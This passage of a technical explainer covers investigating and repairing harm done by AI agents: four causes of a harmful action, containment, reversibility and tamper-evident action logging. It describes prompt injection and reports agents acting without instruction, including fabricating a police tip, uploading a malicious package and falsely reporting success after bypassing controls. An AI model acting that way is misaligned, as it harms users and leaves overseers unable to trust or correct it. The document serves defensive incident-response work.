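# After an AI agent has done harm: detecting, attributing, containing and reversing its actions

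## What remains to be done after an agent has acted

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools it can use to act on other systems over many steps. Companies now let agents answer customers, approve payments and change software. Permission limits, filters and human approval prevent many harmful actions, but not all. When they fail, someone has to notice what happened, stop the agent, find out why it acted, and repair what can still be repaired.

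### Terms

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system as one that receives a high-level goal from a person, breaks it into sub-tasks, and then acts through tools, observes the results and revises its plan in a loop until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. The definition adds that human oversight is much less frequent than the system's actions. This matters to anyone investigating afterwards, because nobody was watching when the agent took most of its actions.

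A *tool call* is one step an agent takes. The model writes the name of a function and its arguments (send an email, to this address, with this attachment), and ordinary software around the model runs the function. An *effect* is a change that an agent's action causes outside the agent, such as a file sent or a payment released. The *operator* is the organisation that runs the agent and sets its permissions. The *principal* is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The operator and principal are often the same company, but a travel firm may operate an agent that books trips for a traveller.

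A *credential* is anything another system accepts as proof that the caller may act, such as a password, key or token. Agents often hold several. Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to catalogue execution roles, API keys (which let one program call another), service accounts and delegation tokens before anything goes wrong.

*Prompt injection* is text that an outsider plants in material an agent reads, and that the agent then follows as an instruction. Syed and colleagues explain that it works because current language models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from other text, and because reading other people's emails and web pages is a normal part of an agent's job.

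Developers have made prompt injection much harder without eliminating it. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reports a test in which attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He calls prevention "impossible in the general case". In the narrower setting of browser use, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attack on Opus 5 across 129 scenarios. These are success rates per attack, so the number of real tasks that go wrong also depends on how often attackers try. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), writing about a system that had withstood 6,000 attempts, grants that training against injection appears effective. He still advises against deploying agents where an injection could do irreversible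 damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

### Three cases

Three invented cases will serve for the whole course of the work.

A retailer's support agent reads and answers customers' emails. It has permission to search the customer database and send email, and it needs both to do its job. One afternoon it emails a file of 4,000 customer records to an outside address.

An accounts agent checks invoices against purchase orders and approves them for payment. It approves an invoice for 48,000 euros from a regular supplier. The amount and the order number are right, but a fraudster has replaced the supplier's bank details with his own.

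A coding agent has write access to a software company's repository, the shared store of its source code. The agent merges code that copies passwords from any machine it runs on. The company's release system then publishes the new version as a package, and other firms' systems install it automatically.

Similar incidents have already happened. ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* reports that OpenAI disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to external platforms, and that a public incident database includes financial transactions by agents. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, reports that a security vendor and 14 other systems installed a malicious Python package during one such incident.

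### Four causes behind the same effect

In the case of the customer records, the mail server's log shows one message with one attachment from the agent's account to an outside address. At least four different sequences of events are consistent with that entry.

- The user asked for it. A member of the support staff told the agent to send the file, perhaps to a private address.
- An outsider's text steered the agent. A customer's email contained a hidden sentence telling the reader to export the database and send it on.
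- The agent chose it unprompted. A customer asked for a copy of her own data, and the agent attached the whole export, which did contain it. "Chose" means only that the model generated the call without any instruction to do so.
- The operator misconfigured the agent. Someone had pointed the tool for attaching a customer's record at the full export, so a perfectly proper call sent out the wrong file.

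The same division applies to the invoice and the code change. For the invoice, an employee working with the fraudster may have told the agent to approve it, or the invoice may have contained hidden instructions. The agent may have skipped a check on the bank details, or the operator may never have given it access to the supplier's previous details.

Each cause calls for a different repair. After a prompt injection, somebody must search for other agents that read the same text. If a tool was misconfigured, every earlier call through it is suspect, including those nobody complained about. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* discusses three sets of incidents that surfaced in July and August 2026, all during security evaluations, and argues that conflating them leads to the wrong remedy.

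Real cases can also have more than one cause. In Anthropic's incidents, both the models' conduct and a faulty set-up contributed. According to TechRadar, the test machines had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation.

It is hard to say how often each cause occurs. Craig Porter, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, predicts that at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions will stem from internal policy violations, including oversharing, unacceptable use and misguided AI behaviour, rather than malicious attacks. TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* reports the forecast but gives no data behind it. Public incident reports won't settle the question soon. Of the 59 publicly reported incidents that the security company Manifold examined, fewer than a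 quarter came with a full account of the root cause, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*

There is at least one careful count of uninstructed actions. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 evaluation runs in July 2026. This included an attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project, which the project's maintainer refused. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the result doesn't estimate how often this happens with commercial products, but it does show that an agent can do this with no outsider involved. US agencies now reserve the term "control incident" for significant uninstructed actions, which excludes those caused by prompt injections.

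### The order of work

The work has seven steps.

1. Record: store what the agent read, which tools it called and what came back, before anyone knows that the record will matter.
2. Notice that a harmful action has taken place.
3. Stop the agent and cut off its credentials.
4. Attribute the action to one or more of the four causes.
5. Trace it, back to the input where the trouble entered and forward to everything that relied on the result.
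6. Reverse the effects, or offset those that nobody can delete.
7. Notify the people affected and, where the law requires it, the authorities.

Only the first steps have a strict order, since recording has to be running already and noticing comes before stopping. After that the steps overlap. The accounts team should ask the bank to hold the 48,000 euros at once, while it is still unclear whether the agent, the supplier's mailbox or a colleague was at fault. Notification also starts early, because legal deadlines may be running and customers can protect themselves only once they know. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the general guide to security incidents from NIST, the US standards agency, also allows for overlap, with recovery beginning "during or after" the response.

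Nobody can call the reversal complete until tracing has found all the effects, and the operator should not restart the agent until attribution has shown what to fix. In October 2026, US agencies issued voluntary practices that call for operators to verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it (summarised in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*).

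Steps in the response can also conflict. Shutting an agent down may erase the working state that would have explained its action, and cleaning up a repository may overwrite evidence. Nelson and colleagues describe the general conflict between recovering quickly and investigating thoroughly, and leave each organisation to decide how to balance the two. That decision is easier to make before an incident. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a review of research on open agent systems, recommends specifying recovery when the agent is deployed instead of improvising it after an incident. The review offers this as a guideline drawn from recurring patterns in the literature, not as a tested mechanism.

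### The exposure window

The *exposure window* is the time from the first harmful action until the agent can no longer act. It has two parts:

exposure window = time to notice + time to stop

Suppose the accounts agent approves 40 invoices an hour. It approves the first fraudulent one at six on a Friday evening, a clerk notices at nine on Monday morning, and cutting off the agent takes half an hour. In that 63.5-hour window, the agent approves 2,540 invoices that somebody must now check. Stopping the agent twice as fast would reduce that number by only ten, whereas catching the fraud on Saturday morning would eliminate most of the work.

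Stopping harm quickly still matters when it spreads by itself. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) scores how well agents clean up after harm on a computer. It includes a grade for speed of containment because data theft or ransomware can escalate within seconds or minutes. That grade measures time from when the recovering agent becomes aware of the harm, so it leaves out the time taken to notice it.

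The few published figures on how quickly harmful agent actions are noticed are unflattering. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on July 18, 2026. TechRadar cites the company as saying that this went undetected for 72 days. Manifold's median of 70 days, reported by IT Brew, measures the time from the first action to public disclosure rather than to detection, so it includes any time the companies spent investigating and deciding what to say. An agent may have been offline for most of that period.

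### Reversible, compensable, irreversible

An effect is *reversible* if the operator can restore the earlier state. It is *compensable* if nobody can delete it but a new action can offset it, as a refund offsets a charge. It is *irreversible* if neither is possible. Each of the three cases can produce effects of all three classes, depending on how far events have progressed.

| Case | Reversible | Compensable | Irreversible |
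|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | The message is still in the outgoing queue: delete it | The file has exposed passwords: replace them | A stranger has read the names and addresses |
| Invoice | The payment is still pending: cancel it | The money has moved: obtain its return or an insurance payment | The money is gone and nobody will make good the loss |
| Code change | The change is merged but unpublished: revert it | The package is out: release a corrected version and warn its users | The code has already copied private data from users' machines |

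So an effect's class can change over time, and delay generally makes effects harder to reverse. Syed and colleagues sort whole fields of use by the likely consequences of failure: irreversible for healthcare and critical infrastructure, significant but recoverable for code deployment and financial account management. This is a sensible way to decide how much freedom to give an agent, but it is too coarse for assessing harm afterward, since a code deployment that leaks private data is no longer recoverable.

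Partial repairs can also be mistaken for complete ones. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes between blocking an event, repairing an object, and repairing its descendants, which are whatever was derived from it. Reverting the code change repairs the object but not its descendants, the copies on other firms' machines. Anyone who claims to have recovered has to identify those descendants, test whether the harmful influence is gone, and disclose what remains out of reach.

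### What ordinary incident response supplies

Much of this is familiar to security teams. The NIST guide (Special Publication 800-61, revision 3) divides the work into preparation (Govern, Identify, Protect) and response (Detect, Respond, Recover), and most of its advice applies to agents unchanged. Responders should rank incidents by risk, with recoverability as one factor, rather than handle them in order of arrival. They should preserve the integrity of evidence even when no prosecution is likely. They should also look for damage beyond the systems already known to be affected, because a superficial search lets the incident continue elsewhere, and check backups before restoring from them. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* advises feeding agent data into existing monitoring tools, since a separate system becomes "a second console nobody watches".

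NIST's definition of an incident fits AI agents less well. Under the statutory wording it uses, an incident jeopardises information or systems "without lawful authority" or violates law or policy. All seven examples in the guide involve an attacker. If a coding agent merges a harmful change unprompted, through an account with permission to merge, there is no attacker, and whether the merge counts as an incident may depend on whether it broke a policy the operator had written. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to update the guide for AI and is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

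Responders have to look for different evidence when an agent acts with legitimate permissions. Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026) observe in *When the Playbook Breaks* that an AI incident need not involve malware, a stolen credential or an intrusion; when a chatbot hands over another customer's data, the network traffic looks like any successful request. Responders have to compare the action with the task because, as Eurasia Review notes, permission to use a tool does not authorise every use of it. Dishonest employees pose the same problem, but containment differs more because an agent can reach many connected services at once. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that isolating a single machine may not stop an agent, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

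Pace is another problem. Porter warns in TechTarget that an AI system may have made thousands of decisions by the time a team investigates. The NIST guide already suggests automating some containment while still letting staff act by hand. Automation looks closer to a necessity when an agent works through the night.

Investigators can question an employee, look for a motive and test the story, but an agent leaves no intention to inspect. An agent asked for its reasons produces more text, which may not reflect the process behind the action, a known failure listed by Syed and colleagues. Its report of what it did can also be false. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg of the security firm NormCyber describes agents that delete data or bypass a control and then report that the task went fine. Running the agent again doesn't settle what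 happened either, since the same malicious prompt may succeed in one session and fail in the next, as Meghnagi and colleagues note. They recommend that investigators reconstruct events from the logs and ask what the agent could have reached as well as what it did.

Those logs may belong to somebody else. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) notes that a service attacked by an agent can see the harmful actions and the accounts they came from, but cannot tell which company's model took them, in which session, or under whose account with that company. Human attackers are hard to identify for the same reason. With an agent, though, the vendor's records may contain the missing evidence, and the victim needs a way to request it.

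## Recording actions so that they can be reconstructed

An investigator can use only what somebody stored before the incident. Suppose the accounts agent's log contains only the line "payment tool called, 18:00, success". On Monday, nobody can tell from that line which bank account the agent approved, what it had read beforehand, or whether a person agreed. The *action record* is the stored description of what an agent did, including inputs, arguments, results and approvals.

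### What to store for each action

Eleven items are enough to reconstruct most actions. Here they are for the fraudulent invoice.

| Item | For the invoice | Without it, nobody can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Friday, 18:00:04 | when the exposure window began |
| Agent and model version | The release of the agent's software and the exact model behind it | whether an update changed its behaviour |
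| Principal | The purchasing department | on whose behalf the agent acted |
| Parent action | The scheduled run that handed over the invoice | what set the approval off |
| Tool | The payment-approval function | what kind of action it was |
| Full arguments | Invoice number, 48,000 euros, complete account number | where the money was meant to go |
| Result | "Accepted" | whether the call went through |
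| Inputs consumed | The invoice, purchase order and supplier entry as the agent read them | whether the invoice contained planted text |
| Policy decision | The rule, its version and the outcome of the check | whether a safeguard failed or never ran |
| Approver | The person, and the text on that person's screen | whether anyone agreed, and to what |
| Receipt | The bank's own reference number | whether the instruction reached the bank |

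*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) groups much the same items under eight headings and presents a prototype that stores them. It records the call that the model proposed separately from the call that actually ran. A difference between the two suggests that the software in between changed the call, which helps investigators tell a misconfigured tool from a misbehaving model. For approvals, the paper recommends recording the wording on the approver's screen as well as the approver's name, and in serious deployments a cryptographic signature that ties the person to that one action. The wording matters because a clerk who clicked yes on "Approve invoice, 48,000 euros?" never saw the bank account, and an investigator who finds only the clerk's name may blame the wrong person.

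The prototype stores hashes of the material an agent has read. A *hash* is a short, fixed-length fingerprint computed from content, and changing a single character produces a different one. An investigator who has a document can compare its hash with the stored one to confirm that it is the document the agent read. But the investigator can't recover a document from its hash, and a web page with planted instructions may be gone by the next morning. So an operator worried about prompt injection should also keep copies of the inputs.

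Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's written reasoning because its form varies between vendors, it raises privacy problems, and vendors' contracts may forbid logging it. Without it, an investigator loses some leads but little reliable evidence.

Storing the items as separate fields rather than lines of text makes them much easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a prompt injection in a synthetic log and looked for the safety check that had evaluated the harmful call. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a query on the policy field returned only the correct one. The gap may be narrower in practice, because the researchers wrote both the incidents and the queries, and they compared against a plain log rather than a mature audit product.

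### Where to record it

An operator can record an agent's actions at four layers, none of which captures everything: the agent, the application that runs its tool calls, the operating system and network underneath, and the system that receives the action.

The agent's transcript contains the text it read and the calls it wrote. It does not prove that those calls ran as written, and any closing summary by the agent may be false. If the agent can edit the transcript, all of it is weak evidence.

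The application layer is the best place to record most of the eleven items, because the application receives the full arguments, runs the policy checks, waits for the approver and gets the result. But it doesn't record actions that bypass it. For example, when the coding agent asks to run a build script, the application logs one call. The script may then start thirty programs, one of which sends a password to a stranger's server.

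The operating system can record those thirty programs, the files they opened and the addresses they contacted. But Zhang (2026) points out in *Right to History* that the operating system's audit tools work at the level of system calls, the small requests that programs make to the operating system, and cannot attribute these to an action by the agent. A log of twenty thousand file reads does not identify the email that led to them or the person who approved the task. Network logs usually give the destination and the amount of data, but encryption hides the content.

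The best evidence that an action took effect is in the target system (the mail server, bank or code repository), where the agent usually can't alter it. A bank's entry for a payment contains the amount and the account, but not the invoice the agent read or the rule that should have stopped the payment.

Recording actions at several layers becomes useful when someone compares the records. If the bank received 40 payment instructions and the application logged 36, four either bypassed the application or disappeared from its log, and both possibilities are worth investigating. The comparison requires an identifier that both the bank and the application hold, which is why it helps to store the receipt.

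Many companies already run monitoring tools that trace an agent's prompts and calls. These are often enough for debugging, but Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Agents* that a dashboard of prompts and tool names can still omit the approvals, the caller's identity and any protection against later edits. Bindschaedler and colleagues add that such tools assume a single, cooperative party both writes and reads the log. That assumption fails when a retailer and its customers dispute what the retailer's agent did. Nian and colleagues base much of their judgement of monitoring tools on a 2024 survey by Dong, Lu and Zhu, so newer products may do better. An operator needn't replace its tracing tool, but should check it against the list above before relying on it.

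### Judging whether a record is good enough

Nian and colleagues set out what a record must contain before an auditor can defend a conclusion from it. A complete verdict, on their account, has five parts:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action, c is its context, ν (the Greek letter nu) is whether it complied with a stated rule, r is the component or chain responsible, and σ is the protection of the evidence. Each part gives one condition, or "dimension", with two metrics.

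*Action recoverability* concerns what happened. Its simpler metric is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record at all:

action coverage rate = relevant actions in the record ÷ all relevant actions

Suppose the accounts agent approved 40 invoices in an hour and the record contains 36 of the approvals. Coverage is 36 ÷ 40 = 0.90. *Record fidelity* is the average share of the necessary fields preserved across the recorded actions. If the invoice number, amount, account, time and result are enough to reconstruct an approval, and all 36 entries have all five, fidelity is 1.0. A log that contained only the words "tool called" 40 times would have perfect coverage but a fidelity close to zero.

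*Lifecycle coverage* is how fully the record captures the attempts, refusals, retries, approvals and handovers around an action. Suppose a validation rule refused the invoice because the bank account was new, the agent updated the supplier's entry, and the second attempt went through. If the record lacks the refusal, the approval looks routine. *Lifecycle phase coverage* is the share of phases that the record captures, and *gap burden* is the total length of the missing phases, in steps or in time. Both measures are necessary because a record with a phase coverage of 0.9 can lack one step or a thousand.

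*Responsibility attribution* concerns the chain from whatever carried out the action back to the principal. For the invoice, this chain might run from the payment tool to the accounts agent, then to a scheduling agent, and then to a finance manager. If the record contains only the tool and the accounts agent, the action does not count as complete when calculating *attribution completeness*, the share of actions with a whole chain. It counts as two links when calculating *attribution chain depth*, the average number of links recorded per action. Signed delegation tokens can supply some of the missing links.

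*Evidence integrity* concerns whether anyone could have altered the record unnoticed. Nian and colleagues grade it in four levels: no protection, storage that only accepts additions, entries linked by hashes, and signed entries. They pair the grade with *verification cost*, the time it takes to check the whole record.

The remaining idea, *policy checkability*, is the most useful in the paper. Checking a rule against a record has three possible outcomes: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the record doesn't contain enough information to decide. The *structural policy decidability rate* is the share of an operator's rules that can be decided from the record. *Audit detection latency* is the time from a violation until the record contains enough evidence to establish it. This differs from the time to notice in the exposure window, because the evidence may have been complete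 at six on Friday evening even though nobody looked until Monday.

Nian and colleagues state as a proposition that a single missing field is enough to make a rule undecidable. Let F be the set of fields that a rule requires, and let S be the nonempty set of steps whose entries could supply them. If some field f in F is absent from the entries for every step in S, the rule is undecidable. This is because deciding the rule requires the entries for S, taken together, to contain all of F. Without f, neither "complied" nor "violated" follows.

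Suppose the company requires a named member of the finance team to approve any payment above 10,000 euros. Checking this rule requires two fields, the amount and the approver. All 36 entries have the amount but none has the approver, so nobody can tell whether the agent followed the rule for the 48,000-euro payment or any other large payment. Recording the four missing approvals would raise coverage from 0.90 to 1.00 but would not answer this question. An entry in another system, such as the finance team's workflow system, could answer it, because S includes the steps in which people give their approval.

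Nian and colleagues concede that this is not a deep result. It also depends on a strict reading of "requires". If the rule also capped all payments at 40,000 euros, the amount alone would establish a violation, with or without an approver. The practical advice still holds, which is to write down the rules and list the fields each one needs before designing the log.

The framework covers only rules that a program can check, such as "No outside email may follow a database export without redaction." It does not cover "Send customers only what they asked for," though breaking that rule is closer to what went wrong with the 4,000 customer records.

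The averages also need careful interpretation. Nian and colleagues observe that existing logs often omit error paths, retries and approvals, so the four missing invoices may well be the ones that matter. Computing coverage also requires the figure of 40, which has to come from outside the log, in this case from the bank. An execution counts as auditable when seven of the ten metrics reach thresholds that the operator chooses, but Nian and colleagues offer no method for choosing them. They also have not yet measured all five dimensions on a single deployed system.

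It is therefore uncertain how far today's agents fall short. The paper comes closest to measuring this with a scan of six open-source agent projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scan found 617 security problems and classed 269 of them as critical. Of the total, 64% concerned tool functions that accept unchecked input from the model. Nian and colleagues use these security flaws as a proxy for gaps in logging, arguing that a project which neglects basic security is unlikely to keep trustworthy records.

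That is plausible, but the number deserves little weight. The researchers built the scanner themselves, and only 134 of the 617 findings fell in its highest confidence tier. A later version produced 680 findings on OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, and automatic sorting dismissed 615 of them as likely false alarms.

### Making alterations visible

Even a complete record is of little use if the agent, an intruder or an embarrassed operator could have rewritten it. A record is *tamper-evident* if later alterations can be detected. The usual way to build one starts with a *hash chain*.

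The software first writes each entry in one fixed format, because the same fields in a different order would produce a different hash. It then computes, for every entry eᵢ,

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

where H is the hash function (SHA-256 in the systems discussed here) and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. So h₁ comes from a fixed starting value and e₁, h₂ from h₁ and e₂, and h₃ from h₂ and e₃. Suppose someone later changes the account number in e₂ to hide the fraud. Anyone who recomputes the chain gets a different h₂, and therefore a different h₃, and neither matches the stored value. Deleting an entry from the middle or swapping two entries breaks the chain in the same way.

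That formula uses no secret, however, so someone who can overwrite the entire log can change e₂, recompute every later hash, and end up with a valid chain. The chain reveals the change only if another party holds one of the original later hashes, or if the log also requires something the forger cannot produce.

A digital *signature* can't be forged without the signer's private key. The recorder signs each entry or batch with this key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. The private key has to be kept where the agent can't reach it. Signatures also don't protect against the key's owner, because a retailer could rewrite its own history and sign the new version. Signing is the top level on Nian and colleagues' scale, so a system can get the top rating even if its operator can rewrite the record.

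A *Merkle tree* lets someone check a single entry without going through the whole log, as a chain requires. The software hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash remains, the *root*. In a log of eight entries, proving that entry 3 belongs under the root takes three other hashes: those of entry 4, the pair 1–2 and the group 5–8. The person checking combines them with the hash of entry 3 in the right order and compares the result with the root.

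Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries (just under 2²⁰) needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. Zhang's implementation, PunkGo, needs 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, for a log of 10,000 entries. With such a proof, the retailer can show one customer the entry that concerns her without handing over anyone else's.

The proof is only as good as the root, and the operator could replace that as well. *Anchoring* means depositing the root where the operator cannot change it. The Agent Flight Recorder seals a batch, of 100 events in most of its tests, and computes the Merkle root Mₜ of batch t. It then links this to the batch before:

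Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

Only the root Rₜ and a pointer to its predecessor go to a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. If an entire batch disappears, the next pointer refers to a batch that is missing. If the operator shows one version of events to its customer and another to its insurer, at most one can match the root on the blockchain.

Blockchain fees for 100,000 events were an estimated 2.30 dollars on a low-cost network and 6,885 dollars on the main Ethereum network, at assumed prices. Most operators need neither network. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a hash chain in write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler for parties who have agreed on an auditor in advance. They see a public blockchain as justified in disputes between organisations that never agreed on whom to trust.

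Write-once storage is also the simplest measure to start with. The log goes to a separate system with separate credentials, where the agent can at most add entries and nobody can change or delete them before a set date.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the layers by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain alone revealed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed changes to the final entry because no later entry contained its hash. Merkle batches detected those changes too. Only anchoring exposed a forked history, and it did so in all ten attempts. However, the 10,000 events filled batches of 100 exactly, so the last entry was always in a sealed batch. Entries in a batch that is still open do not yet have that protection.

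### Gaps that remain in a tamper-evident log

Those last entries are a weakness, because an intruder who has just done damage will want to remove the newest part of the log. Cutting off the last 50 entries leaves a shorter chain in which every link is valid. Only a later hash or a copy of the log stored elsewhere will reveal the cut. Anchoring limits the loss to events since the last anchor, which cover at most 100 seconds at one event per second and 100 events per batch. But an accounts agent that logs 40 approvals an hour would take two and a half hours to fill a batch, so a slow agent should anchor at fixed time intervals instead.

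Hashing a log cannot reveal an action that was never recorded. Bindschaedler and colleagues say explicitly that completeness is not a goal of their recorder. It protects the events it receives, but an action that bypasses it leaves no trace in the log. The best countermeasure is to give the credentials to the gateway that keeps the log and not to the agent, so that a call that bypasses the gateway lacks the password it needs. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that the gateway could in future run in a sealed part of the processor, which can prove to outsiders that the gateway is running a published, unmodified program. Comparing the log with the target system's records is still necessary in either case because it can expose a bypass that nobody foresaw.

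An entry can also be false when it is written. If a tool reports success although the bank refused the payment, the recorder will hash and sign the false report. An intruder who takes over the recording machine can likewise add false entries that are hashed and signed, a limit Schneier and Kelsey described for audit logs in 1999. Entries from before the takeover can still be trusted if an anchor or an outside copy exists.

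Zhang's system is meant for people who run agents on their own computers. Its guarantees hold only against an agent with ordinary permissions. Many people give coding agents full administrator rights, and anyone with those rights can stop the recorder, edit the database and rebuild the Merkle tree.

Nian and colleagues note that signing a log after an incident protects it only from then on and cannot certify that nobody altered it earlier. Even without logs, the agent's output may retain some information about authorship, but this is a poor substitute for recording authorship at the time.

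### What recording costs, and whether blocking is a better use of the money

Nian and colleagues report measurements on Aegis, a firewall from the same research group that stands between the model and its tools. For each call, Aegis extracts the text in the arguments, scans it for signs of risk and applies the operator's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed, hash-chained log entry. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were no longer than about 23 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so nobody would notice the added delay.

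The Agent Flight Recorder is much faster than Aegis, with a median of about 48 microseconds per event, because it only records, whereas the Aegis figure includes a network round trip and the policy check. It stores 512 bytes per event, against 272 for a plain log. That is too small to hold the documents an agent reads, so if an operator keeps copies of them, they will probably take up most of the space. The workloads were largely synthetic, though a replay of five real coding runs also showed an overhead of microseconds.

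Aegis also blocked 48 of 48 attacks, but this is weaker evidence than it seems for spending money on blocking rather than on records. The researchers selected the attacks themselves. Even if the 48 had been a random sample of real attacks, blocking all of them would still be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6%, and a determined attacker will look for the attacks that get through.

Blocking also causes false alarms. Aegis wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). At that rate the accounts agent, with its 40 approvals an hour, would set off a false alarm about every two hours. Somebody in the finance team would get used to overriding them, and after a fraud the investigator will want to know who overrode what. Nian and colleagues argue that allowed actions should be traceable and overrides attributable to whoever made them. The software that blocks a call already has most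 of what this record needs, including the call's arguments, the rule and the decision, so saving it takes little extra work.

### Private data in the record

A stronger objection is that full records are themselves dangerous. If the retailer stores every argument and result, its log will contain the 4,000 customer records that the agent sent out, along with everything else customers have written to it. An intruder could then get this data from the log without breaking into the database.

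The usual solution is to store the proof separately from the content. In the Agent Flight Recorder, the hash chain and the Merkle tree contain only a hash of the content and basic details such as the time and the tool. The content is encrypted and stored elsewhere, so the operator can delete it without breaking the chain.

A master secret yields one key per batch of events, and each batch key yields one key per event. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can confirm that the decrypted text matches the hash in the chain without reading the other 997 events.

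This works as long as everybody cooperates. If a court orders the operator to hand over a batch key, the recipient can open every event in that batch. The batch key also makes erasure difficult. Destroying the key to one event doesn't erase the event while the batch key exists, because anyone who has the batch key can compute the event's key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues decline to claim that their method satisfies the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Nian and colleagues admit that they haven't established which privacy measures leave a record good enough for an audit.

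The objection is a good reason not to store everything in one readable file, but the retailer still needs a log, because without one it couldn't tell its customers whose data had left. For a large attachment, the operator can store a hash and the list of record numbers instead of a second copy. The text of incoming emails is harder to leave out, because that is where a prompt injection would be. Keeping it only briefly and tightly restricting access is probably the best compromise available.

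### Legal duties to keep logs in the European Union

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems technically allow events to be recorded automatically over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer during use. A *provider* develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name, while a *deployer* uses it. An agent's operator is normally the deployer and may also be the provider.

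Article 12 specifies which fields a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that the article also doesn't require cryptographic tamper evidence. A company could probably comply with Article 12 and still be unable to say who approved a payment.

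Keeping logs is a separate duty from recording them. The EU AI Act's *Article 19* requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, according to *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the Act.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, the date still given in older texts, including Zhang's. According to the law firm Steptoe, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain all three articles. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028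 to AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but a separate provision applies to systems that public authorities use.

The support agent, the accounts agent and the coding agent would probably not count as high-risk, so their operators have to choose a retention period themselves. Six months is a reasonable minimum. The fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, so an operator who deleted log entries after 30 days would have lost the record of it before anyone looked.

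## Noticing a harmful action after it has happened

Even with a complete record, a harmful action goes unnoticed until a person or program compares what the agent did with what it should have done. Signals that something is wrong can come from the system the agent acted on, the agent's own record, false entries planted as traps, or outsiders who suffer the consequences.

### Where the signals arise

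The target system is usually the easiest place to start, because ordinary business controls already run there. Finance teams check invoices against purchase orders. The fraudulent invoice would pass that check because its amount and order number are correct, but comparing its bank account with the one the supplier used last time would catch it. The retailer's mail server can flag unusual recipients and large attachments. A support agent writes to new addresses all day, so a new recipient is a poor signal alone but a good one when combined with a file of 4,000 records. For the coding agent, a scanner can search each merged change for code that reads stored passwords or contacts unfamiliar addresses.

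The agent's record also includes its task, which the target system usually doesn't have. Comparing the task with the agent's actions can reveal a mismatch even when every call was permitted. For example, a customer asked about her own order and the agent opened the full database export, or a coding agent was supposed to fix a date format and edited the installer. The comparison doesn't help with the invoice if the agent took the same steps it takes for every other invoice.

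A *planted record*, also called a honeytoken or canary, is an invented entry that no legitimate task should use, so any use of it is suspicious. The retailer could add a fictitious customer to its database and have the mail server search outgoing attachments for her name. The software company could leave a decoy password on its build machine and watch for attempts to log in with it. Planted records produce few false alarms if the operator exempts routine jobs such as backups and hides the list of decoys from the agent. They do not help with the invoice, because the fraudster used a real supplier and a real order.

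Outsiders often notice a harmful action first, but the operator may not hear about it from them. During a security evaluation, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious Python package to the public repository PyPI, and 15 systems installed it. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour. Anthropic itself identified the incident on 24 July 2026, a day after it began reviewing stored transcripts.

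The delays below are rough estimates, and assume that someone has set up the check.

| Signal | Customer records | Invoice | Code change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target system | Large file to a new address: minutes | Changed bank account: same day | Code scan: minutes, unless the code is disguised |
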